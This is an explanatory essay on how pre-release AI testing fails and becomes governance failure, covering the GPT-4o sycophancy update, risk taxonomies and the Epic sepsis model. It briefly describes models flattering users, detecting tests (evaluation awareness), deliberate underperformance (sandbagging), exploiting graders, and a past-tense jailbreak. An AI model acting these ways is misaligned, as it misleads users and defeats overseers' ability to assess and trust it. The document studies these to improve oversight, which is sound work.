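# Governance failures in the assessment of AI systems before release

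## What pre-deployment assessment is, and when its failure is a governance failure

Pre-deployment assessment is any test, audit or forecast meant to help people decide whether and how to release an AI system. The assessor may be the developer (the company that builds the system), a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or an independent organisation. A deployer, such as a school or a hospital, then puts the system to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that drew on more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments rely partly on such tests for highly consequential decisions about release, but concludes that the tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

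In every field that tests things, some assessments give a wrong answer or none, which is a measurement failure. A governance failure occurs when rules and oversight bodies do not manage a risk adequately. A measurement failure becomes a governance failure when the people who decide on release act on the assessment as if it were sound evidence.

### Capability, behaviour and effect

Suppose a company sells schools a chatbot that tutors 14-year-olds in algebra. The chatbot can solve quadratic equations correctly and show clear working. This is a capability, something the system can do when someone tries to get it to. In ordinary sessions with pupils, it also tends to call muddled work excellent. This is a behaviour, something the system tends to do in given conditions. At the end of the year, the pupils sit an exam without the chatbot. Any difference between their results and those they would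 have got if the school had never bought it is an effect, a change in people, firms or society that the release caused.

Evidence about a system's capability, behaviour or effects does not establish the other two. An AI tutor that never makes a mistake may leave pupils knowing less, because they copy its working. Its flattery might do harm, or it might keep a discouraged child working for another half hour, and nobody can tell which from the transcripts alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about much graver risks, also separates capability from behaviour, because a demonstration that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Effects are even harder to assess, because they depend on things outside the system, such as how much homework the teacher sets and what the pupils would otherwise have done with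 the time.

The common assessment methods cover different parts of this. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, such as a thousand algebra problems, and it mostly measures capability. In red teaming, people or automated programs act as adversaries and look for inputs that make the system misbehave, for instance by coaxing the tutor into doing a pupil's whole assignment. An audit is a formal review of whether a system, or the organisation behind it, meets a standard, and auditors may look at procedures and paperwork as much as at the model. In a human trial, researchers compare people who use the system under controlled conditions with people who work without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex coding tasks when they used AI, though they believed it made them more productive, which no benchmark of the AI alone could have shown.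 An impact assessment is a reasoned forecast of whom a system will affect and how. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems.

### The five steps of an assessment

Whatever the instrument, an assessment runs through the same five steps, and it can go wrong at each.

1. Choose what to ask. If the tutor's developer asks only whether the algebra is right, no later step will bring up the flattery or the exam results.
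2. Measure. The assessor runs the test. The benchmark problems may have been in the model's training data, in which case the score partly reflects memory. The model may also recognise that it is under test and behave differently, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.
3. Infer what release would do. Forty volunteers who used the tutor for a fortnight are thin evidence about a whole country's pupils using it for years, with teachers who have changed their lessons to suit.
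4. Decide. Someone compares the forecast with a standard of acceptable risk, then releases the system, restricts it, delays it or drops it.
5. Correct. After release someone watches what happens (post-deployment monitoring) and changes or withdraws the system if the forecast was wrong. This step fails if nobody collects the exam results, or if nobody has the power to act on them.

Measurement failures occur at the first three steps, and at the fifth when monitoring misses something. A rule or an institution turns them into governance failures, usually in one of two ways. In the first, the assessor finds no evidence of harm, and the decision-maker treats this as evidence that there is no harm and therefore as permission to proceed. Bengio and colleagues warn against reading red-team results this way, since red teams often miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited.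 In the second, there is a warning but nobody has the means to act on it. A teacher on the pilot scheme may notice that pupils have stopped checking their own work, but if the approval form has no place for her observation and no official has to read it, the approval goes through.

Both happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how the update got through review. One failure was in choosing what to ask. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but no test in the release process tracked it. The other failure was poor validity, meaning that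 a test did not measure what OpenAI used it to judge. The company ran a trial with a small number of users, recording signals such as thumbs-up ratings and which of two replies people preferred, and those users seemed to like the new model. But people can like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could well have scored higher.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had meanwhile reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their concerns against the good numbers and launched, a decision it now describes as wrong. Its procedures gave such concerns little weight. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while those for hallucination and deception served more to track progress. OpenAI has since announced that it will add a sycophancy test to its release process, which improves the measurement. It has also promised to block launches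 over behaviour problems, on qualitative signals alone if necessary, even when user trials look good. This second change addresses the governance failure and is probably more important, because the next unwelcome behaviour will be one that nobody has yet written a test for.

OpenAI corrected the model's behaviour quickly. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about a day. But its account gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad encouragement in the meantime.

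### Ignorance that is well governed

Uncertainty about what a model can do is not in itself a governance failure. In 2025, several developers found that their tests could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They were as uncertain as developers have been in many bad decisions, but they responded by releasing the models with additional safeguards as a precaution. Many had set out this response beforehand in an if-then commitment, under which specified protections apply if a model reaches a certain level of capability or the developer cannot show that it falls short of that level.

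An education authority that doesn't know whether the algebra chatbot helps pupils learn could take the same approach. It might let twenty schools use the chatbot for one term, keep the human tutors on, set an exam without the chatbot at the end, and name an official who can cancel the contract. This authority knows no more than one that buys the chatbot for every school based on a benchmark score, but only the second has failed at governance.

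The weakness of the weapons-test example is that the developers set the thresholds themselves and judged for themselves how much risk remained after the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating such judgements before release. By their own rules, the companies handled the missing answer well, but no outsider had to judge whether those rules were good enough.

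### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until a technology's effects are visible before deciding what to do is often a bad way to deal with poor forecasts. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy in Britain, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

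Even diligent assessors cannot know many of a young technology's effects, because it is still changing and many of those effects do not exist before release. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. By then, the technology is harder to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. By the algebra tutor's third year, lesson plans depend on it, the school has let its human tutors go, and parents expect it.

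Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless, though people who cite him often leave this out. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, keeping alternatives available, and preferring options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what correction would cost. He also distrusted reliance on a few experts. Genus and Stirling recount the case of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for an incorrect threshold for safe exposure. Later critics have found the division between early and late too sharp, since people keep reshaping a technology while it spreads. Staged release, in which a developer widens access group by group, gives the developer a chance to make changes during that spread.

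How far the dilemma applies to AI depends on what one hopes to reverse. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes it worse, because continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors means that people may recognise the bad consequences only after significant harm. Yet OpenAI replaced a faulty model in about a day, a much easier correction than those Collingridge studied in nuclear power and high-rise housing. A developer can easily change software that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Changing the software doesn't undo its effects in either case. The school can switch the tutor off overnight, but it cannot rehire its staff as quickly or undo a year group's lost learning in algebra.

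### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for policymakers, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Leading AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess, and major legislation typically takes years. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

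The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's in that bad rules, as well as the technology, can become entrenched. This matters for assessment because caution can also harm people. An authority that bans the tutor for lack of evidence may be taking a good teacher away from pupils who have no other. Neither dilemma settles which error is worse, but both imply that somebody will have to decide before the evidence is in, so what a rule prescribes when the answer is missing matters a great deal.

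Better tests would make that case less common. The same authors use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and they give three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often reach the right option by a shortcut. Second, even a valid benchmark score does not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the untuned models. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way in which a system will fail. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful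 requests into the past tense.

Test scores often overstate what a system can do in a messy workplace, but tests can also miss a dangerous capability or an unwelcome behaviour. An assessor therefore cannot correct for these errors by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that better evaluation would let policymakers decide faster and with more confidence. That is plausible for the first two of the three reasons, which concern the quality of tests. It is much less plausible for failures that nobody has thought of, and the article itself recommends testing throughout a system's life, which implies that some answers come only after release. Even a perfect test would not help where nobody has to act on the result.

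### Why the harm counts as socioeconomic

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, lists governance failure among socioeconomic harms because a failed assessment can harm people other than the developer. If the algebra tutor turns out to weaken pupils' grasp of algebra, the developer has already been paid. The losses fall on the pupils, the human tutors whose hours the school cut, and the taxpayers who fund the remedial classes. None of them took part in the developer's decision to release the product or the school's decision to buy it.

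Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as a market failure. Companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is an AI system used to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. Competition also discourages testing, because a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. Legal relief is uncertain because responsibility is spread among the developer, the firms that build on the model, the deployer and the user.

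Many users choose these systems freely and gain from them, and delaying a release also harms people who have no say in the decision. But an adult who picks a chatbot knows far less about its test results than the developer does, and a pupil or a dismissed tutor did not pick it. Collingridge wanted people in that position to have a say in decisions about technology, but, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify them in advance.

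## Where risk taxonomies place failed assessment

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists governance failure among socioeconomic harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI, then labelled them by cause and by the kind of hazard or harm involved. The paper recommends the repository to developers as a checklist for design reviews and to auditors as a structure for audits. The label on a failed test therefore affects whether engineers or institutions think the problem is theirs to fix.

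### How the repository labels a risk

The label for cause has three parts: entity, intent and timing. The entity is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk, or "other" where the two interact or the source document is vague. Intent records whether anyone expected the outcome. Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, with a third category for risks that occur at both stages or at no clear stage. Deployment means that end users, not only developers, are using the product. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain, for example, is a human, intentional, post-deployment risk.

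Slattery and colleagues sort risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains, with 24 subdomains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety and limitations of AI systems. They acknowledge that many risks belong to several subdomains, but the coder assigns each entry only the most relevant one. The coders followed the wording of the source document and tried not to guess what its authors had meant.

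Externalities are a good reason to put governance failure in the socioeconomic domain, but the category also came from the way the taxonomy was built. The team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, tried to fit the entries into its six areas, and revised it where they did not fit. Competition between developers and other failures of governance were among the most common entries that did not fit, and the final scheme has a subdomain for each, alongside inequality and environmental damage. The team discarded some entries about governance because they did not describe a risk. One said only "Governance - Regulation", without explaining how regulation was a danger.

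Of the coded entries, 13% describe risks that occur before deployment and 62% describe risks that occur after it. The remaining 25% cover both stages or give no clear time. These shares depend on which risks authors chose to write about and how finely they divided them, so they don't measure how much harm to expect. The timing label records when a risk occurs, which may be long after someone could have caught it. If an AI tutor leaves pupils worse at algebra, the risk is post-deployment, even if the assessment that missed it took place a year earlier. Slattery and colleagues say the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not collect, but they worry that too much attention to the period after release could obscure threats from development itself.

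Governance failure is the exception to this pattern because it is the only subdomain in which the largest group of risks, 40%, occurs before deployment. It makes up 4% of the entries and appears in 27% of the documents.

### Governance failure and its neighbours

A failed assessment could plausibly belong in any of these subdomains:

- Governance failure (6.5) covers inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that do not keep pace with AI development, so that governance is ineffective and nobody can manage the risks appropriately.
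- AI possessing dangerous capabilities (7.2) covers systems that develop, access or receive capabilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm. Examples include deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, which means that a system can copy and sustain itself.
- Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) covers systems that do not perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, and whose errors can have significant consequences, especially in critical applications.

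The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has nearly the same wording for all of them, but some subdomain numbers differ. Fraud is 4.2 on the website and 4.3 in the paper, and cyberattacks are the reverse.

In their supplement, Slattery and colleagues list three difficulties under governance failure. The first is that no comprehensive framework assigns legal responsibility when an opaque AI system causes harm, and courts are used to judging human intentions and actions. Developers may then have too little reason to take safety engineering seriously, and people harmed by the systems may have no recourse. The second is that regulation is slow, since new rules need proposals, consultation and debate while the systems keep changing. The third is that governments often cannot get developers and deployers to act safely, frequently because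 the companies have expertise and proprietary data that regulators lack.

None of these is a problem with tests. The regulators' lack of information comes closest, but there the company is assumed to know what its system does. OpenAI had all the expertise and data it needed when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but a regulator with full access to its files would have found no test for sycophancy in them.

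### One entry and the places it could go

One way to test the scheme is to try to file an entry about assessment, such as "Difficulty of identification and measurement of capabilities" from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). Members of the AI Standards Lab wrote this catalogue for people who draft technical standards and codes of practice, particularly under the EU's AI Act, and placed it in the public domain so that drafters can copy text from it. Each item is either a source of risk, such as leaked benchmark questions, or a measure against risk, such as benchmarking.

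The catalogue is meant for the stage of safety engineering when a team asks what could go wrong. It does not specify when to use any given measure. Gipiškis and colleagues write that the hardest stage is arguably a later one, when someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that decision combines technical and moral judgement. They think that in the context of the AI Act, neither the safety team nor its managers should make the moral part of the decision alone.

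The entry explains why the capabilities of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many distinct tasks, are harder to measure than those of a system with one fixed purpose. The possible risks are more varied, and there are no good metrics for them. An algebra tutor built on a general-purpose model can probably also draft a love letter or explain how to pick a lock, and nobody has a list of everything else it can do. Large models may also have emergent properties, which testers cannot predict by extrapolating from the benchmark scores of smaller models. There is also no principled way to work out these properties from a system's components and weights. Gipiškis and colleagues give the harmless example of an image generator that makes better pictures when the user adds a specialised prompt, which smaller or less advanced generators did not do.

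A coder could treat this case as a failing of the system and choose "lack of capability or robustness". The supplement lists four ways a system can fail to fulfil its purpose: it may lack a skill, meet conditions unlike those in its training, react badly to disturbed or hostile inputs, or have oversights and bugs in its design. Only the last is close to this case, since a developer who cannot measure a system may well overlook a flaw in it. But the category still fits poorly, because the image generator worked better than anyone had expected, and a perfectly reliable system can be just as hard to measure as a flawed one.

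The case for filing the entry under dangerous capabilities is better. The supplement notes that such capabilities may emerge unpredictably during development or training, which is very close to what Gipiškis and colleagues describe. However, every capability is difficult to measure, even in a system that has no dangerous ones. Filing the entry here assumes that the system has a dangerous capability, which the testers could not determine.

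The entry fits under governance failure if testing counts as an oversight mechanism, because a test that misses capabilities is then inadequate oversight. A standards body or a government institute could also supply some of the missing metrics. But it seems harsh to blame an institution for lacking a method that nobody has, and the entry describes only a measurement failure, with nobody yet relying on the result. Another entry in the catalogue, on the limited coverage of capability tests, belongs under governance failure much more clearly, because in it developers use the results to decide whether the model is safe to deploy.

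A fourth candidate is lack of transparency or interpretability (7.4), which includes the trouble auditors have when they cannot see how a system works. The sentence about components and weights would fit there.

If the coder can choose only one category, governance failure is probably best, because the people who decide on release can act immediately. They can delay the release, restrict it or begin with a small group of users while the capabilities remain uncertain. An engineer who reads the entry under dangerous capabilities would look for a capability to remove, and there may not be one.

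The labels for cause are also hard to assign. Nobody decides to make a model hard to measure, so the entity is presumably "other" and the intent either unintentional or unclear. The timing may also be "other", even though the failure affects tests that take place before release. Gipiškis and colleagues write that emergent properties may arise during training or deployment, and the coding rules put risks that span both stages under "other".

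### How coders have filed similar entries

PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes records from the repository, lists the catalogue's entries on evaluation under different domains. One entry, "Insufficient benchmarks for AI safety evaluation", is about the shortage of good safety tests compared with tests of programming or mathematics. Gipiškis and colleagues add that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general performance, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. According to PromptRiskDB, the coders placed this entry under governance failure and before deployment, with "other" for both entity and intent.

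Developers sometimes use one language model to score another, and the grader may be flawed, for example by preferring longer answers. PromptRiskDB's entry on this problem, *General Evaluations (Incorrect outputs of GPAI evaluating other AI models)*, is under subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. This may be because the entry also covers the risk that a model trained on such grades could learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. But a preference for longer answers is hardly a goal in conflict with human ones, and a developer who relies on these grades when deciding on release has the same problem as one who relies on a weak benchmark.

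PromptRiskDB's *Strategic underperformance on model evaluations* is an even odder case. It concerns tests that do not reveal a model's full capability. The underperformance may result unintentionally from training or be caused by malicious actors or the developers themselves. The coders chose 7.1 for this too. That code fits a model that has learned to hide its capabilities, but not a company that makes its model look weaker to pass a safety test, which would be a clear governance failure.

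Reasonable coders could differ on these judgements, and the repository does not measure how often they would. Three people did the coding. One person handled each entry and consulted the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users can reliably categorise new risks with their scheme. The high agreement they report between reviewers, such as on 21 of 23 records in one trial, concerned which documents to include. The entries on evaluation would be a good place to start testing the scheme, because there are only a few dozen of them and the boundaries are blurred.

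PromptRiskDB lists 56 entries under governance failure. Sixteen come from the catalogue of Gipiškis and colleagues, and 15 of those are labelled pre-deployment. Another nine come from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, six of them pre-deployment. No other document in the displayed rows contributes a pre-deployment entry. PromptRiskDB is a copy of a database and may have lost or altered records, but its counts agree well with the published figures. The percentages that Slattery and colleagues give for the subdomain fit a total of 58 entries, 23 of them pre-deployment, and the two catalogues account for 21 of those 23.

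The finding that governance failure occurs mainly before deployment therefore depends on the two catalogues. Without them, a little over 30 entries would remain, perhaps two of them pre-deployment, and governance failure would no longer be an exception. Most of the remaining entries concern weak law rather than faulty tests. One entry in PromptRiskDB, for example, covers liability for opaque systems, poor exchange of data between organisations, and regulators who know less than the technology giants. The idea that a faulty test is itself a failure of governance comes mostly from two of the 74 documents.

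The numbers also depend on how finely an author divides a subject. Gipiškis and colleagues have six entries for contamination, the leaking of test material into a model's training, depending on whether it involves the raw data, the labels, a translation and so on. Another author might have covered the same problem in one entry, giving it a sixth of the weight in the repository's statistics.

### Sources, harms and failed safeguards

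A more basic objection is that the scheme mixes mechanisms with harms, which Gipiškis and colleagues keep separate. They define a harm as a negative event or social development that brings loss to people, property or the environment. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, including an inadequate safeguard. By these definitions, a contaminated benchmark is a risk source and a patient's poisoning is a harm, with many events between the two.

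Governance failure is not a harm in this sense, because a weak rule injures nobody until a system does something that a better rule would have prevented. The repository nevertheless lists it alongside job losses and environmental damage. Slattery and colleagues say their causal taxonomy covers what comes before a risk and their domain taxonomy covers consequences, so an inadequate oversight mechanism would seem to belong with the causes. But the causal taxonomy has no category for it, because it records who or what caused a risk, whether on purpose, and when, and none of this shows that a safeguard failed. Gipiškis and colleagues remark that their risk *sources* correspond to what the repository calls *risks*.

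The repository can be defended for including both harms and failures of testing because it was meant to organise existing literature, which constantly mixes the two. Limiting it to harms would have excluded most of what the literature says about testing. This is a good defence of the repository as a library, but it is less convincing for the repository as a source of statistics, since a count that adds benchmark leaks to job losses has no clear unit.

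*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2025) lists 13 categories of systemic risk separately from 50 sources of such risk. Systemic risks are those that threaten society at large, for example by harming public health or fundamental rights. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, by contrast, counts failed safeguards as risks in their own right, including incorrect risk testing and unrepresentative risk testing. Testing of an AI tutor would be incorrect if it measured only whether the algebra was right when the danger was that pupils would stop thinking, and unrepresentative if it included only keen volunteers.

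| Catalogue | What it classifies | Its entries under governance failure that arise before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks as other documents describe them: sources, harms and failed safeguards together | About 23 of 58 |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Sources of risk, including failed safeguards, and separately the measures against risk | 15 of 16 |
| Uuk and colleagues | Systemic risks to society, and separately their sources | None |
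| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Risks of building and using AI, including failed safeguards | 6 of 9 |

The catalogues by Gipiškis and colleagues and by IBM are the better starting points for an assessor who wants to know what can go wrong with a test. The one by Uuk and colleagues is more useful for starting with a harm to society and asking what might cause it. None of them traces a specific faulty test through the decision it informed to the harm that followed, as an investigator would have to do after an accident.

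### What follows from calling it governance failure

The label draws attention to problems that improving a model would not solve. The catalogue's entries on auditing are the clearest examples. A developer may choose its own auditor, or choose from a few firms that hope to work for it again. An auditor may lack the skill or staff to examine everything that a passing report appears to cover. Another may find a serious flaw but be obliged not to publish it. In all these cases, good governance would change what the public learns about the model, even if the model itself stayed the same.

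The label does not show which hazard the test was meant to detect. Leaked algebra questions and leaked questions about pathogens are the same kind of benchmark fault, but the second leak could matter much more. The repository's other labels do not show this difference either, because it does not record how likely or severe any risk is, or how risks interact. The label also does not show whose governance failed, since it covers both a developer that ignores its own testers and a parliament that passes no law.

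When coders classify an incident by its harm instead, the governance failure does not appear among the governance entries. The supplement mentions training that encourages sycophancy as a source of misinformation, so a coder might reasonably have filed the GPT-4o update under misinformation. Anyone who then used the governance entries to study failures of oversight would miss OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts.

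Using the subdomains as a checklist creates a harder problem. Slattery and colleagues suggest that an organisation can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it addresses each relevant subdomain. Governance failure is then one item among 24. But a developer relies largely on its tests to show that it has addressed discrimination, privacy and dangerous capabilities, and if the tests are unsound, they provide little evidence that it has. A list that treats all items as equal doesn't show that confidence in the others depends on sound assessment.

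The label for cause can also lead policymakers to the wrong remedy. Slattery and colleagues propose that regulators might address risks from human decisions through training requirements, and risks from the actions of AI systems through technical standards. This works poorly for faulty tests. The shortage of safety benchmarks is classified under the entity "other", which matches neither remedy, although a technical standard for benchmarks is an obvious response.

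Giving each failed test two labels, one for the hazard it was meant to detect and one for the safeguard that failed, would solve much of the classification problem. A benchmark that misses a model's knowledge of pathogens would then appear under both dangerous capabilities and governance failure. The simple percentages would no longer add up to 100, but that seems a small loss because they mean so little.

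### What experts and lawmakers make of it

In a 2026 MIT survey, 272 experts rated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to lead to catastrophe. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the survey defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm to society. The experts gave every risk, including governance failure, at least a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. Five risks remained above 10% even assuming better mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

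Governance failure is not among those five, but this is weak evidence that it matters less. Better mitigation consists largely of better governance, so the question comes close to asking how dangerous governance failure would be if there were less of it. The categories also overlap. If a regulator approves a model based on a poor test and someone uses the model to make a weapon, an expert could count the resulting deaths under weapons, dangerous capabilities or governance failure, and most people would probably think of the weapon first. According to TechTarget, a consistent theme in the responses was that the most significant risks reflected systemic misuse and a breakdown of governance as well as technical failures. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a co-founder of Trustible, pointed out that the experts also broadly agreed that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks were the least responsible for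 them.

Lawmakers appear to give governance failure a lot of attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the project behind the repository, used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, on their coverage of the 24 subdomains. Governance failure was among the five subdomains that the most documents covered, along with security vulnerabilities, lack of capability or robustness, privacy and transparency. Environmental harm, the centralisation of power and the devaluation of human work were among the least covered, although the repository places them in the same domain as governance failure.

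This result is much weaker than it looks. Most of the documents are English-language proposals from the United States federal government, so they do not represent the world. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the language model tended to report coverage where there was none when a text contained language about governance. This is a minor problem for most subdomains, but it could account for much of the score for governance failure, since nearly every bill contains such language. A bill that sets up an AI advisory committee could score well without requiring any testing. To find out whether the law deals with failed assessment, someone would have to search these documents for provisions that specify what happens to a release when the test is unsound or inconclusive.

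## Measuring what a system can do and how it behaves

A hospital eventually learns which patients had an infection, so it can compare predictions with what happened. Most organisations that use AI have no such definite outcomes for comparison. A fairly simple medical program therefore shows more clearly than any chatbot how far a developer's test results can differ from results in use.

### The Epic sepsis model

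Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. In 2018, the hospital software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an accuracy of 76–83%, but University of Michigan researchers measured it at 63% in a 2021 study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays, as Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

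These percentages are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 50%.

The two results differed because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently and counted different scores, not because either had miscalculated. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and ignored any score that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, of the Michigan team, said that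 Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic's test had poor validity for what hospitals wanted to know, which was whether the software would warn them of something they had missed.

The software also raised many false alarms. It flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

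Studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model at different hospitals found AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools found that the sepsis model's AUROC averaged 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

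Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study was published, so the study does not appear to have prompted the new version.

The new version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is much better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROC values of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range the study found.

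Even so, a model with a good AUROC can raise many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the model flags about 25 of those 41 visits, along with about 163 visits without sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model.

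### Limited coverage

A test has limited coverage when it leaves out situations or abilities that matter. The second Epic model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour without one. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Michigan's respectable figure of 0.82 describes only the remaining 70% of its cases, and a manager who saw only that figure would not know this.

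Nobody can count the untested abilities of a general-purpose model. Gipiškis and colleagues describe three kinds of ability that tests for dangerous capabilities tend to miss: those that are hard to assess, those that cost too much to verify, and those that stay hidden because safety training makes the model refuse. In the last case, the assessor may ask exactly the right question and still get no useful answer.

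### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a system's full capability. It includes how they word the prompts, how many attempts they allow, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. When elicitation is weak, the score reflects the testers' methods as much as the model.

A few years ago, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that tests can establish a lower limit on what a system can do but never an upper one.

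*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can tell a test from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered questions such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and used them for every model. Li and colleagues searched for the best set of questions for each model and found that the fixed questions had understated the ability by up to 0.08 in AUROC. The best and worst of the 12 models they tested differed by only 0.13, so a poor choice of questions could easily change a ranking.

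Success on a test proves that a model has a capability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the skill. The model may have refused, or it may have needed another prompt, a tool or more attempts. Some researchers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

A failed attempt to elicit a capability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the attempt was likely to succeed if the capability was there. Suppose testers initially think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. A failure lowers that chance to about 4% if their methods would expose the capability nine times in ten, but only to about 23% if their methods would expose it three times in ten. Testers rarely know how likely their methods are to expose a capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way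 to tell whether anyone has elicited a model's best performance, and nobody who saw the 5% result could have inferred the 100% result from it.

A long search by skilled people is better evidence of a model's limits than a quick one, so "never an upper limit" is a little too strong as practical advice. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that, for misuse by humans, testers need to find more than an attacker would, not everything a model could do. A developer can give testers an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training. When METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to a "railfree" version and to the model's raw reasoning. Such an advantage lasts only while the weights are secure. Once anyone can download them, attackers can do whatever the testers did, and can continue for years.

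### Leaked answers and saturated benchmarks

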